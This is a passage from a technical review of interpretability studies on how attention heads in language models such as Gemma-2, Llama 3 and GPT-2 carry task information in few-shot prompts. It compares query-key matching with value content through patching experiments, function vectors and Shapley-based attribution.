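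Within this small space they found directions along which the output rises and falls in regular waves as $k$ increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A wave of period 10 has the same height at 7, 17 and 27, so it can record the last digit of $k$ but not the tens digit. The table illustrates this with plain cosines, plus a sine for the second wave of period 10. The waves in the model have their own phases and amplitudes.

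| Period | k = 7 | k = 17 | k = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 10, cosine | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| 10, sine | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| 25 | −0.19 | −0.43 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.64 | −0.54 | −0.97 |

The first four rows are the same for 7, 17 and 27 and identify the final 7. Only the last two rows distinguish 17 from the other two numbers. If a head kept only the first four coordinates, the model should therefore answer 45 + 17 with a number that ends in 2 but may have the wrong tens digit.

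When Hu and colleagues kept only the four "unit" dimensions of a head's output, the model mostly got the last digit right, even when the whole answer was wrong. When they removed those four dimensions, the model often got the last digit wrong, and these errors accounted for nearly all its wrong answers. Removing only the period-2 direction had little effect, probably because the two waves of period 10 already determine whether $k$ is odd or even.

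A compact code like this may be common where tasks differ in only a few respects. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive this expectation from simplified regression models of in-context learning in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They add that finding such a subspace doesn't recover the full circuit.

A head's output doesn't show whether its information came from the attention weights or the copied values. A head can write a graded quantity into its output through its attention weights alone. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* describes three heads in GPT-2 small that do this. At 90–100% of positions, they attend most to the first token, whose value vector is always the same. The amount of attention they give it closely tracks the current position ($R^2$ of 0.91 to 0.996). Their outputs therefore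 carry the position in the text, even though the value they mostly copy never changes. Someone who saw only those outputs might conclude that the heads had copied the position.

### What the values contain at each demonstration

For addition, Hu and colleagues examined the values themselves in the most important of the three heads. They took each $u_j$, the value after the output matrix but without the attention weight, projected it onto the head's six dimensions, and measured how much of it remained.

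They used a prompt whose five demonstrations each added a different number. Both the attention weights and the size of the projected values peaked at the label tokens. They compared the projected value at each label token with the head's average output for every $k$ from 1 to 30. The best match was always the output for the number added in that demonstration. For example, the value at the label in "12 → 29" points in the direction for 17.

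This is the most direct evidence so far for the content account. The value at the label token holds the difference between answer and input, which is the rule itself and appears nowhere in the prompt as a token. In a pure matching head, that value would hold the answer, 29. The test input comes later in the text, so it can't have influenced the value. Earlier layers must have brought the 12 to the position of the 29 and compared the two, though the study doesn't trace how.

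Hu and colleagues illustrate both measurements only with single, randomly chosen prompts and give no average over many. They also never replaced the values while keeping the attention weights fixed, so they measured what the values contain but not how much the answer depends on that content. In the addition task, every demonstration shows the same $k$ about equally clearly, so there is little to gain from using query-key matching to weight some demonstrations more than others. The result therefore provides little evidence about tasks in which some demonstrations are much clearer than others.

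The demonstrations also combine in a more complicated way than plain averaging. For each $k$, Hu and colleagues took 100 prompts in which all five demonstrations added $k$. They measured how strongly the residual stream at each label token pointed in the direction for $k$, and correlated these strengths for each of the ten pairs of label tokens. Averaged over the thirty tasks, the negative correlations added up to −2.01 and the positive ones to 0.27. When one demonstration gave a weak signal, others tended to give a stronger one.

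This would steady the total. If each of the five signals has a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is 5 plus twice the sum of their pairwise correlations, or 5 + 2 × (−1.74) = 1.52, compared with 5 if the signals were independent. The correlations could not have summed to less than −2.5, because variance can't be negative, so the observed −1.74 is a large effect.

Hu and colleagues interpret the correlation as self-correction, in which later demonstrations compensate for errors in earlier ones. The correlation alone doesn't show which demonstrations influence which, but a label token can only receive information from earlier tokens, so any direct influence must run from earlier demonstrations to later ones. If they are right, self-correction is a form of contextualization that changes the values, but only modestly, because each label token still showed its own difference in the prompt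 with conflicting demonstrations. However, they measured the signals before the head applied its value matrix and attention weights, so the sum above isn't the head's actual output, and they don't establish the mechanism.

### Attention and values across all heads

*Attention Mean Fields* applies a similar split to every head in a model. From ordinary web text, the researchers calculated how much attention a head usually pays from one word to another, and what value each word usually has. Together these give the output $\hat o$ that the head would produce if it treated every word in its usual way. The actual output $o$ differs from it by exactly

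$$o - \hat o = \sum_t (\alpha_t - \hat\alpha_t)\,u_t + \sum_t \hat\alpha_t\,(u_t - \hat u_t)$$

where $t$ runs over the different words in the prompt and the hats mark the usual weights and values. The first sum comes from unusual attention and the second from values that have picked up something from their context. Unlike the split into matching, content and interaction, this one has only two terms. The interaction hasn't gone away. It is part of the first sum, which multiplies the change in attention by the actual values, so some of what counts as attention here depends on the values as well.

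The researchers measured both parts on four kinds of prompt. The few-shot prompts had five demonstrations of tasks such as antonyms, capital cities and plurals. The table gives the difference between the direction of a head's output and the expected direction, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. This difference is divided between the two sums and averaged over all heads.

| Prompt | GPT-2, attention | GPT-2, values | Gemma-2 2B, attention | Gemma-2 2B, values |
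|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Few-shot | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary text | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Random tokens | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The attention part is larger than the value part in every case, but it is large even for random tokens, which contain no task. The researchers therefore compared each kind of prompt with the random tokens. The value part distinguishes few-shot prompts from random tokens, differing by about seven standard deviations in both models. The attention part differs by less than one, and in Gemma it is lower for few-shot prompts.

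However, these results depend heavily on the choice of control. Ordinary text contains no demonstrations, yet its value part is nearly as large as that of few-shot prompts, because words in any coherent text take on meaning from their neighbours. Compared with ordinary text, few-shot prompts raise the value part by only 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.03 in Gemma, while they raise the attention part by 0.07 in GPT-2 and not at all in Gemma. Most of the value part is therefore not specific to the task. The averages also include hundreds of heads that may have nothing to do with the demonstrations, and the researchers didn't test how changing either part affects the answer.

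They did intervene with whole outputs. For each head, they subtracted the expected output from the average output on few-shot prompts for one task and used the remainder as a function vector. In Gemma-2 2B, they compared the ten heads with the largest remainders against ten chosen with Todd and colleagues' patching method. The table shows accuracy on prompts without demonstrations.

| Task | Patching-selected heads, plain output | Patching-selected heads, remainder | Remainder-selected heads, plain output | Remainder-selected heads, remainder |
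|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital city | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

The two sets share only two or three heads, and the heads selected by remainder are about six layers earlier. For antonyms and past tenses, two largely different groups of heads can each supply a working vector, which is a reason not to assume that a single set of heads holds a task. For capitals, only one group works. Subtracting the expected output doesn't separate the attention part from the value part, so the success of these vectors is no better evidence for the content account than the success of earlier function vectors.

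### The kind of answer and the particular answer

In GPT-2 small, the same procedure gave a vector that made the model name a capital city for all 120 test inputs, but almost never the right one. The vector carried the kind of answer but not the rule for choosing it. The addition tasks showed a similar split in a much larger model, where three heads supplied $k$ and others apparently supplied what all the tasks share.

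Yang and colleagues look for this division in classification. Their label-set heads ("task recognition heads") are those whose output $a$ at the answer position has the largest component in the space spanned by the output directions of the labels. Their mapping heads ("task learning heads") are those for which

$$\frac{\text{average of } a \cdot (w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}}) \text{ over the wrong labels}}{\text{size of } a \text{ within the label space}}$$

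is largest, where $w$ is the direction that raises a label's logit. A head that promotes all labels equally therefore scores high on the first measure and zero on the second.

Ablating the top 3% of label-set heads in Llama 3 8B reduced the share of answers that were one of the labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the same number of mapping heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced that share by only about 10%, so the model still usually answered with a label, but more often the wrong one. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters in the demonstrations' sentences, ablating the mapping heads had little effect. This suggests that these heads use the demonstrations, although accuracy had already dropped towards chance, so ablation could not reduce it much further.

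Both scores depend only on a head's output. Neither the scores nor the ablations can show whether a mapping head favours the right label because it attends to matching demonstrations or because the values it reads already favour that label. The overlap with induction heads is also less informative than it appears. This study defines an induction head as any head with high total attention from the answer position to the label tokens, whether or not those labels belong to matching demonstrations. A head that reads all the labels and copies them will meet this definition and also score high as a label-set head.

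Yang and colleagues also added up each group's outputs over many prompts and injected the sum into prompts without demonstrations. On most models, the label-set heads restored much more accuracy than the mapping heads. Averaging could explain this gap by itself, because the mapping heads' outputs change with the test input and so partly cancel. In the addition tasks, however, $k$ is the same for every test input, so averaging preserves it. The mapping heads gave the better vectors in a task of writing positive or negative film reviews, which has no fixed set of answers.

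In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) argues that late MLPs, rather than attention heads, determine the kind of answer the model gives. Kim took the outputs of late MLPs at the answer position of a prompt whose demonstrations paired names with foods, and patched them into a prompt that paired names with sports. In OPT-1.3B, an older model with 24 layers, this raised the probability of food words in 100% of trials. To transfer a particular pairing, Kim copied the whole residual stream at the answer position after layer 22 from a prompt that paired Tim with basketball into one that paired Tim with tennis. The model then answered "basketball" in 62% of cases.

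Kim presents the two figures as a double dissociation between the type of task and its specific pairings, but they aren't comparable. The 100% figure counts any shift in probability towards a list of food words, while the 62% figure requires one exact word as the top answer. The patches also differ, since one replaces only MLP outputs and the other replaces everything at that position. With layers numbered from 0, only one layer remains after layer 22, so the second patch mostly moves an answer the model has already computed and gives little evidence about how the model found the pairing.

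The MLP result still matters for a question about attention because an MLP works on one position at a time, so its only information about the demonstrations is what attention heads have already brought to that position. The MLP may then turn this information into a clearer signal about the kind of answer. A test that counts only what heads add directly to the output would miss that step. Kim patched after the heads had moved the information, so the result doesn't show whether they carried it through query-key matching or through the values they copied.

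The finding about the kind of answer has broader support. In eight transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, patching in late MLP outputs from another prompt of the same category preserved on average 114% of the demonstrations' effect on the answer's probability, compared with 1% for a different category. The figure can exceed 100% because a patch can strengthen the effect. Kim also found a similar signal in the late layers of Mamba-370M, which has no attention heads, so the signal isn't unique to models with attention.

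The figure for pairings comes from OPT-1.3B alone. Kim attributes failures to attention shifting to recent demonstrations, based on 11 errors among 24 test items. In eight of those errors, the model gave another demonstration's answer. Kim counted any such answer as "recency bias", wherever in the prompt it came from, and inferred the fault in attention from the answers themselves. The effect of prior knowledge is also unclear, because Kim reports 83.3% success for answers the model already favoured and 41.7% for the others, but reverses the two figures when discussing applications.

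## Crossing the two routes in a factorial experiment

Finding a rule in the values doesn't show how much the model's answer depends on it. To measure that, researchers need to change the attention weights and the values independently and compare four runs: neither changed, only the weights changed, only the values changed, and both changed. Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment on contextualization, the flow of information between demonstrations. They built on work by Bakalova and colleagues, who had separated this flow from the later step in which heads collect information at the answer position.

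### What demonstrations pass to one another

Bakalova and colleagues worked out which positions in a prompt need to exchange information. To stop position B from reading position A, they replaced A's keys and values with those from a random-word prompt that had the same number of tokens. They did this in every layer and head, but only for B, so all other positions still read the originals at A.

They first kept only the connections from each demonstration's input to its own answer, from each answer to the answer position, and from the test input to the answer position. The model then has to process the demonstrations separately before combining them, a step they call aggregation. Next they restored the connections from each input to the next input and from each answer to the next answer. The table gives accuracy in Gemma-2 2B with ten demonstrations and 100 test inputs per task.

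| Task | Full model | Demonstrations processed alone | Neighbouring demonstrations connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 94% |

Larger models still need contextualization. When demonstrations were processed alone, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 scored 16% on capitalisation and the 27-billion-parameter one scored 34%, while both full models scored 100%. The gap was smaller on capital cities, at 12 percentage points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger.

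For capital cities, the restored connections carried only information about the kinds of inputs and answers involved. Replacing the earlier countries with other countries did no harm, but replacing them with random words did. The answer position usually needs more than this from the demonstrations. When it read keys and values from wrongly paired demonstrations, such as "Canada → Beijing", the model failed on four of the five tasks. The exception was naming an athlete's sport, where the model kept over 90% of its accuracy, so for that task it is enough to know that people are paired with sports.

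Contextualization matters more when many demonstrations are ambiguous. Bakalova and colleagues built past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten demonstrations were ambiguous, like "put → put". The full model got 95% right. Processing each demonstration separately lowered accuracy to 56%, and connecting neighbouring demonstrations raised it only to 68%, so here the model also needed connections between more distant demonstrations and through the separators.

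To find out which demonstrations benefit from the exchange, they then replaced the keys and values that the answer position reads from the answers of either the ambiguous or the clear demonstrations. The replacements came from prompts that were entirely ambiguous or entirely clear.

| Demonstrations replaced | Source of the replacements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| Seven ambiguous | All-ambiguous prompt | 90% |
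| Seven ambiguous | All-clear prompt | 94% |
| Three clear | All-ambiguous prompt | 2% |
| Three clear | All-clear prompt | 46% |

The last row is surprising. The replacements there are good past-tense demonstrations, but they come from prompts without any ambiguous neighbours, and accuracy falls by almost half. Contextualization must therefore change the clear demonstrations when ambiguous ones are present. It could change their keys, so that they attract more attention, or their values, so that they encode the past-tense rule more strongly. The experiment doesn't show which, because the replacements changed both at once.

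Bakalova and colleagues replaced keys alone and queries alone on ordinary prompts, using other prompts for the same task. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points on any task, and the largest change was an increase. This is good evidence that, on these tasks, the heads don't look for demonstrations that resemble the test input. It doesn't support their further conclusion that task information reaches the answer position only through the values, because the replacement keys came from the same task and still contained anything that marked it. The mixed account also predicts no change here, since the demonstrations in these prompts are about equally clear.

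### A function vector as a weighted sum

Wang and colleagues took up the question in six models: Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They first checked whether one can break a prompt's function vector into contributions from its demonstrations. For each demonstration $i$, they let the answer position read only that demonstration and the test input, and recorded the resulting function vector $v_i$. They then fitted weights $w_i$ so that

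$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

where $v_{\text{FV}}$ is the function vector of the whole prompt. In Gemma-2 2B, the fitted sum closely matched the real vector. The average cosine between them was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction, and the sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation ($R^2 \geq 0.875$).

A head's output is always a weighted sum of values, but the attention weights differ from prompt to prompt. The fit uses a single set of $w_i$ for a whole batch of prompts, so it works only if each position contributes about the same proportion in every prompt.

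Part of the fit still comes from what all prompts for a task have in common. When Wang and colleagues used the $v_i$ of one prompt to reconstruct the function vector of another, the cosine was often 0.80–0.85 and $R^2$ 0.70–0.80. When they scrambled the directions of the $v_i$, both measures fell to about zero. The cosine of roughly 0.93 should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 0.83, not zero.

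The reconstructed vectors also recovered most of the real vectors' effect when added to prompts without demonstrations. On two tasks and two Gemma models, vectors reconstructed for twenty-demonstration prompts reached 82% to 112% of the real vectors' accuracy. The fit was worse in these cases, with cosines as low as 0.85 and $R^2$ as low as 0.69.

The fitted weights show which demonstrations dominate. The table below covers five-demonstration prompts in which the clear demonstrations were in positions 2 and 4, and it gives those positions' share of the total weight in Gemma-2 2B. In the "isolated" model, Wang and colleagues zeroed attention between different demonstrations and between the demonstrations and the test input, but the answer position could still attend to everything.

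| Task | Isolated | Intact |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 46% | 77% |
| Simplified to traditional Chinese | 56% | 73% |
| English to Japanese | 46% | 69% |
| English to French | 57% | 69% |
| Capitalising a word | 53% | 92% |
| Past tense, with no ambiguous demonstrations | 36% | 49% |

The last row is a control with no ambiguous verbs. Contextualization still raises the share of positions 2 and 4 by 13 points there, because it reduces the heads' preference for the latest demonstrations. With ambiguous verbs, the share rises by 31 points, so more than half of that increase seems to depend on which demonstrations are clear.

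### Keys that mark a clear demonstration

A demonstration can contribute more to the sum because it gets more attention or because its value changes. Wang and colleagues tested the keys alone by swapping them between clear and ambiguous demonstrations in the isolated model.

Even in the isolated model, function-vector heads attended more to clear demonstrations than to ambiguous ones. Replacing the keys of the ambiguous demonstrations with keys from clear ones removed this difference, and so did the reverse replacement. Either replacement made all the keys the same kind, and attention again depended mostly on position. The keys therefore cause the difference. However, this test measured only attention in Gemma-2 2B, not whether the resulting function vectors worked better.

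Contextualization then strengthens the preference for clear demonstrations. In past-tense prompts with three clear and seven ambiguous demonstrations, the clear ones received 32% of the attention paid to demonstrations in the isolated model and 61% in the intact one. On average, a clear demonstration therefore received 1.1 times as much attention as an ambiguous one in the isolated model and 3.7 times as much in the intact one.

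To compare tasks, Wang and colleagues measured how evenly the heads spread their attention. If $p_i$ is the share that goes to demonstration $i$, the measure is the normalised entropy

$$\hat H = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

which is 1 when all $n$ demonstrations get the same share and 0 when one of them gets everything. On ordinary tasks in Gemma-2 2B, contextualization left it close to 1. On four of the five ambiguous tasks it lowered the entropy by 0.07 to 0.16, depending on the number of demonstrations. On the fifth, English to Japanese, the fall was only 0.02 to 0.05.

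The difference may come from what makes a demonstration ambiguous in each task. In the other four tasks, the answer repeats the input, as in "menu → menu" or "Jupiter → Jupiter". In the Japanese task, the answer is a translation that would also be correct in Chinese. The keys may therefore partly mark whether an answer repeats its input, which is much easier to detect than whether a demonstration is informative. The fitted weights in the Japanese task still moved by 23 points towards the clear demonstrations, so repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

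Wang and colleagues also prove that ignoring ambiguous demonstrations is the best strategy in a simplified setting. Their model has a single softmax head between two flexible networks and is trained to identify which of two tasks, A or B, a prompt demonstrates. The training loss penalises large values and a second network whose output changes steeply. The model separates the tasks with the smallest penalty by giving every clear demonstration of A the same value $u$ and every clear demonstration of B the value $-u$. An ambiguous demonstration fits both tasks, so it must have a different value, such as 0. If 80% of the attention went to clear demonstrations of A and 20% to ambiguous ones with value 0, the head would output only $0.8u$, so the best solution puts no attention on the ambiguous ones.

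In this model, the values carry the task information, and the queries and keys determine which values contribute to the output. The proof concerns the best possible solution, which training may not reach, and it assumes just two tasks.

### Four runs and how to divide the credit

The main experiment crosses the isolated and intact models. Wang and colleagues ran both on the same prompt and recorded the queries, keys and values that every head uses at the answer position. They then built function vectors from each combination. If $s$ is the run that supplies the queries and keys and $r$ the run that supplies the values, a head's output is

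$$o(s, r) = \sum_j \alpha_j^{(s)}\, u_j^{(r)}$$

They scored each function vector by adding it to prompts without demonstrations and measuring accuracy. The score, $F(s, r)$, is this accuracy rescaled so that the isolated model gets 0 and the intact model gets 1. They tried many layers and many scaling factors, up to 25 in Gemma-2 2B, and kept the best result, so $F$ depends mostly on the function vector's direction. If the demonstrations receive less total attention in a run, the vector is weaker, but the scaling can largely make up for it.

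Suppose the accuracies are $F(0,0) = 0.40$, $F(1,0) = 0.60$, $F(0,1) = 0.45$ and $F(1,1) = 0.75$ (these numbers are invented). Contextualization adds 0.35 in total. Contextualized queries and keys add 0.20 when the values are isolated and 0.30 when they are contextualized, so their contribution depends on which change comes first. Wang and colleagues avoid choosing an order by averaging the two, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value:

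$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

$$\phi_{V} = \tfrac12\big[F(0,1) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(1,0)\big]$$

In the example, matching gets (0.20 + 0.30)/2 = 0.25 and the values get (0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.10.

The two shares always add up to the total, which is 0.35 here, because $F(1,0)$ and $F(0,1)$ cancel when the two formulas are added, leaving $F(1,1) - F(0,0)$. Wang and colleagues write that this happens when the effects are additive, but additivity is not required. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which divides a head's importance among queries, keys and values separately and so needs eight runs, correctly treats this as a general property of the method.

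The sum is therefore no evidence that the two routes work independently. To check that, one has to calculate the interaction,

$$I = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

which is 0.10 in the example. The Shapley formula gives half of it to each route. By themselves, contextualized queries and keys add 0.20 and contextualized values 0.05, and another 0.05 brings each to its share. All four cases below have the same shares and the same total.

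| $F(0,0)$ | $F(1,0)$ | $F(0,1)$ | $F(1,1)$ | Matching share | Value share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

In the third row, contextualized values help only when the queries and keys are also contextualized, whereas in the fourth row they help only when the queries and keys are not. The shares alone don't distinguish the four models.

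Interactions of this kind can be large. Qiu and colleagues measured the four terms of their decomposition on 64 questions about images, with eight demonstrations each. On average, changed attention weights made up 29.2% of the four terms' summed sizes, changed values 25.7%, information copied directly from the demonstrations 25.1%, and the interaction 20.0%. The interaction mostly pointed against the overall change, and most strongly against the value term (cosine −0.73).

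The comparison is not exact, because the changed weights and values in Qiu and colleagues' decomposition belong to the test input's own tokens. They also measured the size of changes in head outputs, and a large change need not affect the answer. But their result shows that one can't assume the interaction is small.

### Where contextualized values help

Wang and colleagues ran the experiment on five ordinary and five ambiguous tasks, with 3, 5 and 10 demonstrations. They also used two orders for the ambiguous tasks, which gave 15 ordinary and 30 ambiguous combinations per model. They counted a route as active if its share of the gain was at least five percentage points. The table covers the ambiguous tasks.

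| Model | Matching only | Values only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 8 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 24 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 93 | 3 | 53 | 31 |

Matching was active in 146 of the 180 combinations. The values were active in 56, nearly always together with matching. This pattern held in every model.

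The role of the values varies much more. They were active in 22 of 30 combinations in Gemma-2 9B but only 3 in Gemma-2 27B and 1 in Llama 3.1 8B. The largest model in each family relies least on contextualized values, but this doesn't establish that size is the cause, because the middle Gemma-2 model uses them most and the Llama 3.1 model is the only one of the six with instruction tuning.

On ordinary tasks, contextualization often made little difference, and neither route was active in 48 of 90 combinations. Matching was active in 37 of the other 42, and the values were active in 17. Gemma-2 2B is an exception. The values alone were active in four of its 15 ordinary combinations, and matching alone in two. Bakalova and colleagues found that contextualization in this model passes on information about the kinds of inputs and answers, which could plausibly improve the values.

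Contextualized values sometimes made the function vector worse. The table doesn't show how often, because it groups routes that lower accuracy with routes that have no effect. For example, a combination listed under "matching only" may be one in which matching raised accuracy and the contextualized values lowered it.

To see how contextualization changes the values, Wang and colleagues kept the intact model's attention weights and compared the average function vectors produced with isolated and contextualized values. The cosine similarity between them ranged from about 0.75 to 0.98. On ordinary tasks it was usually above 0.9 with three demonstrations and lower with five and ten, as expected if each added demonstration contributes something to the later ones.

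On ambiguous tasks, the contextualized values brought the function vector closer to the vectors from all-clear prompts and, to a lesser extent, to those from all-ambiguous prompts. These shifts don't explain when new values help, since a vector can move in a sensible direction on average and still do worse on particular prompts.

### A share of the gain is not a share of the task

The experiment divides only $F(1,1) - F(0,0)$, the improvement from contextualization, between the two routes. Whatever the function vector achieves without contextualization is included in $F(0,0)$, which the formula doesn't assign to either route. These results therefore don't establish that attention heads carry task information mainly through query-key matching.

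That part can be large. In the invented example, it is 0.40 of the final 0.75. In the real past-tense and copying tasks, Gemma-2 2B scored 93% and 96% with each demonstration processed alone, so the values at each answer must already have held most of what the model needed. The high cosines also support this, because they show that replacing contextualized values with isolated ones barely changes the function vector's direction in many cases.

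A different baseline could reverse the result. In the example, matching accounts for 0.25 of the 0.35 gain, or 71%. Suppose the baseline were instead a prompt of random words, with an accuracy of 0. Combining the real attention weights with the random words' values would still give 0, because those values contain no task information to select. Combining the real values with the random prompt's weights might give 0.60, since even a rough average of good descriptions identifies the task. The same formula would then attribute 0.075 of the gain to matching and 0.675, or 90%, to the values. Both percentages would be correct for the same model, because each describes the gain over a different baseline.

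The isolated model is also an unusual baseline because Wang and colleagues set the attention between demonstrations to zero. This removes both task information and the evidence that the prompt repeats a fixed pattern of inputs and answers. Bakalova and colleagues used random words in the same format to keep that evidence. Some of the gain attributed to matching in the factorial experiment could therefore come from recognising the format, although this wouldn't explain why attention shifts towards the clear demonstrations in particular.

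Composition between heads also makes the two routes harder to separate, because the intact model's queries and keys may improve the function vector by using information that earlier heads copied through their values.

The experiment shows that when a prompt mixes clear and ambiguous demonstrations, letting information pass between them helps mainly by changing how much attention each one receives, as the mixed account predicts.

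### Weights from one task, values from another

A more direct test would combine the attention weights from one task with the values from another. Suppose one prompt translates English words into French and another translates the same words into Spanish, with every answer the same number of tokens long. Both prompts end with "dog", so the correct answers are "chien" and "perro". The researcher computes the function-vector heads' outputs at the answer position for all four combinations of attention weights and values.

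| Attention weights from | Values from | Answer if the values hold the rule |
|---|---|---|
| French prompt | French prompt | chien |
| Spanish prompt | Spanish prompt | perro |
| French prompt | Spanish prompt | perro |
| Spanish prompt | French prompt | chien |

Even if the answer matches the task the values came from, query-key matching could still carry task information, because no reweighting of Spanish values can produce a French description. It is more informative to measure how much accuracy falls when the right values are combined with the wrong task's attention weights. If accuracy doesn't fall at all, the weights direct the heads to the demonstrations but carry nothing specific to the task.

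The attention weights can determine the task only if the values contain both rules. One could use a prompt with French translations in the odd positions and Spanish ones in the even positions, and keep its values fixed. The weights would come from other prompts of the same length, with clear demonstrations in either the odd or the even positions. If changing only the weights switched the answer from "chien" to "perro", selecting demonstrations would be enough to select the task. A control using weights from prompts with the same arrangement but different words would show how much the answer varies when only the words change.

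No published study appears to have run this crossing with few-shot demonstrations of two such tasks. Gao and Gao's exchange of "foo" and "bar" comes close, but its outcome fits both the matching and the content accounts.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reports the closest experiment outside few-shot prompting. It studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times in a row, on graphs in which each node points to one other node. In one run, the model should step from C to D. In the other, it should step from A to B, but the graph also contains a step from C to E. Combining the first run's attention weights with the second run's values should make the model look up C in the second graph and find E, an answer that neither run gives by itself.

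The small models answered E in 77.8% of cases. Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model that read sentences about people passing letters to one another, gave the equivalent answer in 71.1%. When Wu and colleagues replaced the heads' whole outputs instead, the small models gave the first run's answer, D, in 80.9% of cases, and Ouro-2.6B did so in 93.8%. The weights thus determined which positions the heads copied from, while the values carried the information copied.

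They also crossed two operations on the same input, one that moves one step along the graph and one that moves two. Swapping only the attention weights switched which target the model reached, so in this case the weights did carry the choice of operation. However, a learned adjustment to the model's internal state, rather than demonstrations, selected the operation. Every possible answer also appeared in the input, so attending to the right position was enough. This makes the task more like copying "foo" or "bar" than like naming a capital that appears nowhere in the prompt.

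*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports half of such an experiment, in small transformers trained to infer a hidden variable from a context. The possible variables form a tree. From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers replaced the keys for one context with those for another. The error was large when the two variables lay on branches that separate early in the tree and the replacement began in an early layer. It was negligible when the variables were closely related or the replacement began in a late layer. The keys in these models therefore depend on the particular context. However, the experiment has no matching run in which only the values change, and part of the effect may pass through the values in later layers.

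## What the query vector contains and where it comes from

An earlier head can copy task information to the answer position, and a later head can then use it in its query to direct attention. This use of an earlier head's output in a later head's query is called Q-composition.

Let $x_t$ be the stream at the answer position before an earlier head adds its output $\sum_j \alpha_j u_j$. Leaving out normalisation, a later head's score for position $i$ is proportional to

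$$(W_Q x_t)\cdot k_i + \sum_j \alpha_j\,(W_Q u_j)\cdot k_i$$

If the demonstrations change the values $u_j$, they change the earlier head's output by the content route. The second term then carries that change into the later head's attention weights, which is the matching route. In the earlier two-position example, another head could have copied in the query of +1 or −1. The two accounts can therefore both be right about the same model, with the content account describing the earlier head and the matching account describing the later one.

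### A question moved from one prompt to another

Variengien and Winsor found early evidence of such a sequence in 2023, on tasks without demonstrations. They saved the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and patched it into a second prompt. Suppose the first prompt contains a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, and the second contains a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. The model would answer "Bob" if the patch did nothing, "Valencia" if it moved a finished answer, or "Paris" if it moved only the question.

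In Pythia-2.8B, the effect of patching depended on the layer. Patching before layer 13 did not change the model's answer to the second prompt, and patching after layer 27 made it give the first prompt's answer. With patching at layers 15 and 16, the model answered the first prompt's question using the second prompt's story, as accurately as it answers ordinary questions.

Variengien and Winsor repeated the test on 15 tasks in 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The models could solve the task in 106 of the model-task pairs. In 98 of those, the combined answer got, at the best layer, at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a correct answer. The effect was weak in large models on one task, finding an earlier match in a list of random strings.

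The patched stream came from a run that never mentioned Paris, and the patch could not change the keys and values in the second story because that story comes before the patched position. The simplest explanation is that later heads turned the transplanted question into queries. Because the patch replaced the whole stream, the heads could instead have copied several candidates from the story, with a later MLP selecting one. Measurements in Pythia-2.8B favour the first explanation. After the patch, the later heads' attention patterns and direct effects on the answer differed by less than 12% from those on a prompt that actually paired that question with that story.

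The individual heads were less general than the overall pattern suggests. For example, one head retrieved the city only when it was Cusco, and others retrieved other cities. The question seems to be represented in a common form that many specialised heads can use.

### A selection rule in the queries alone

Later work by Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, replaced only the queries in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each prompt lists several items and then asks for the one that fits a rule, such as being a fruit. The researchers took the queries of 79 heads at the end of one prompt and patched them into a prompt with a different list and a different rule.

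They chose the heads by training a mask to make this patch work on object types, then tested the same heads on other rules. The table shows how often the model picked the item that fits the transplanted rule when choosing among the items in the new list.

| Rule moved with the queries | Model followed it |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Landmark's country | 57.6% |
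| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhyming with a given word | 4.1% |

The queries seem to hold the rule itself, since the patch still worked 80% of the time when no item in the first list fitted the rule, so there was no answer to carry over. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model pick a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases.

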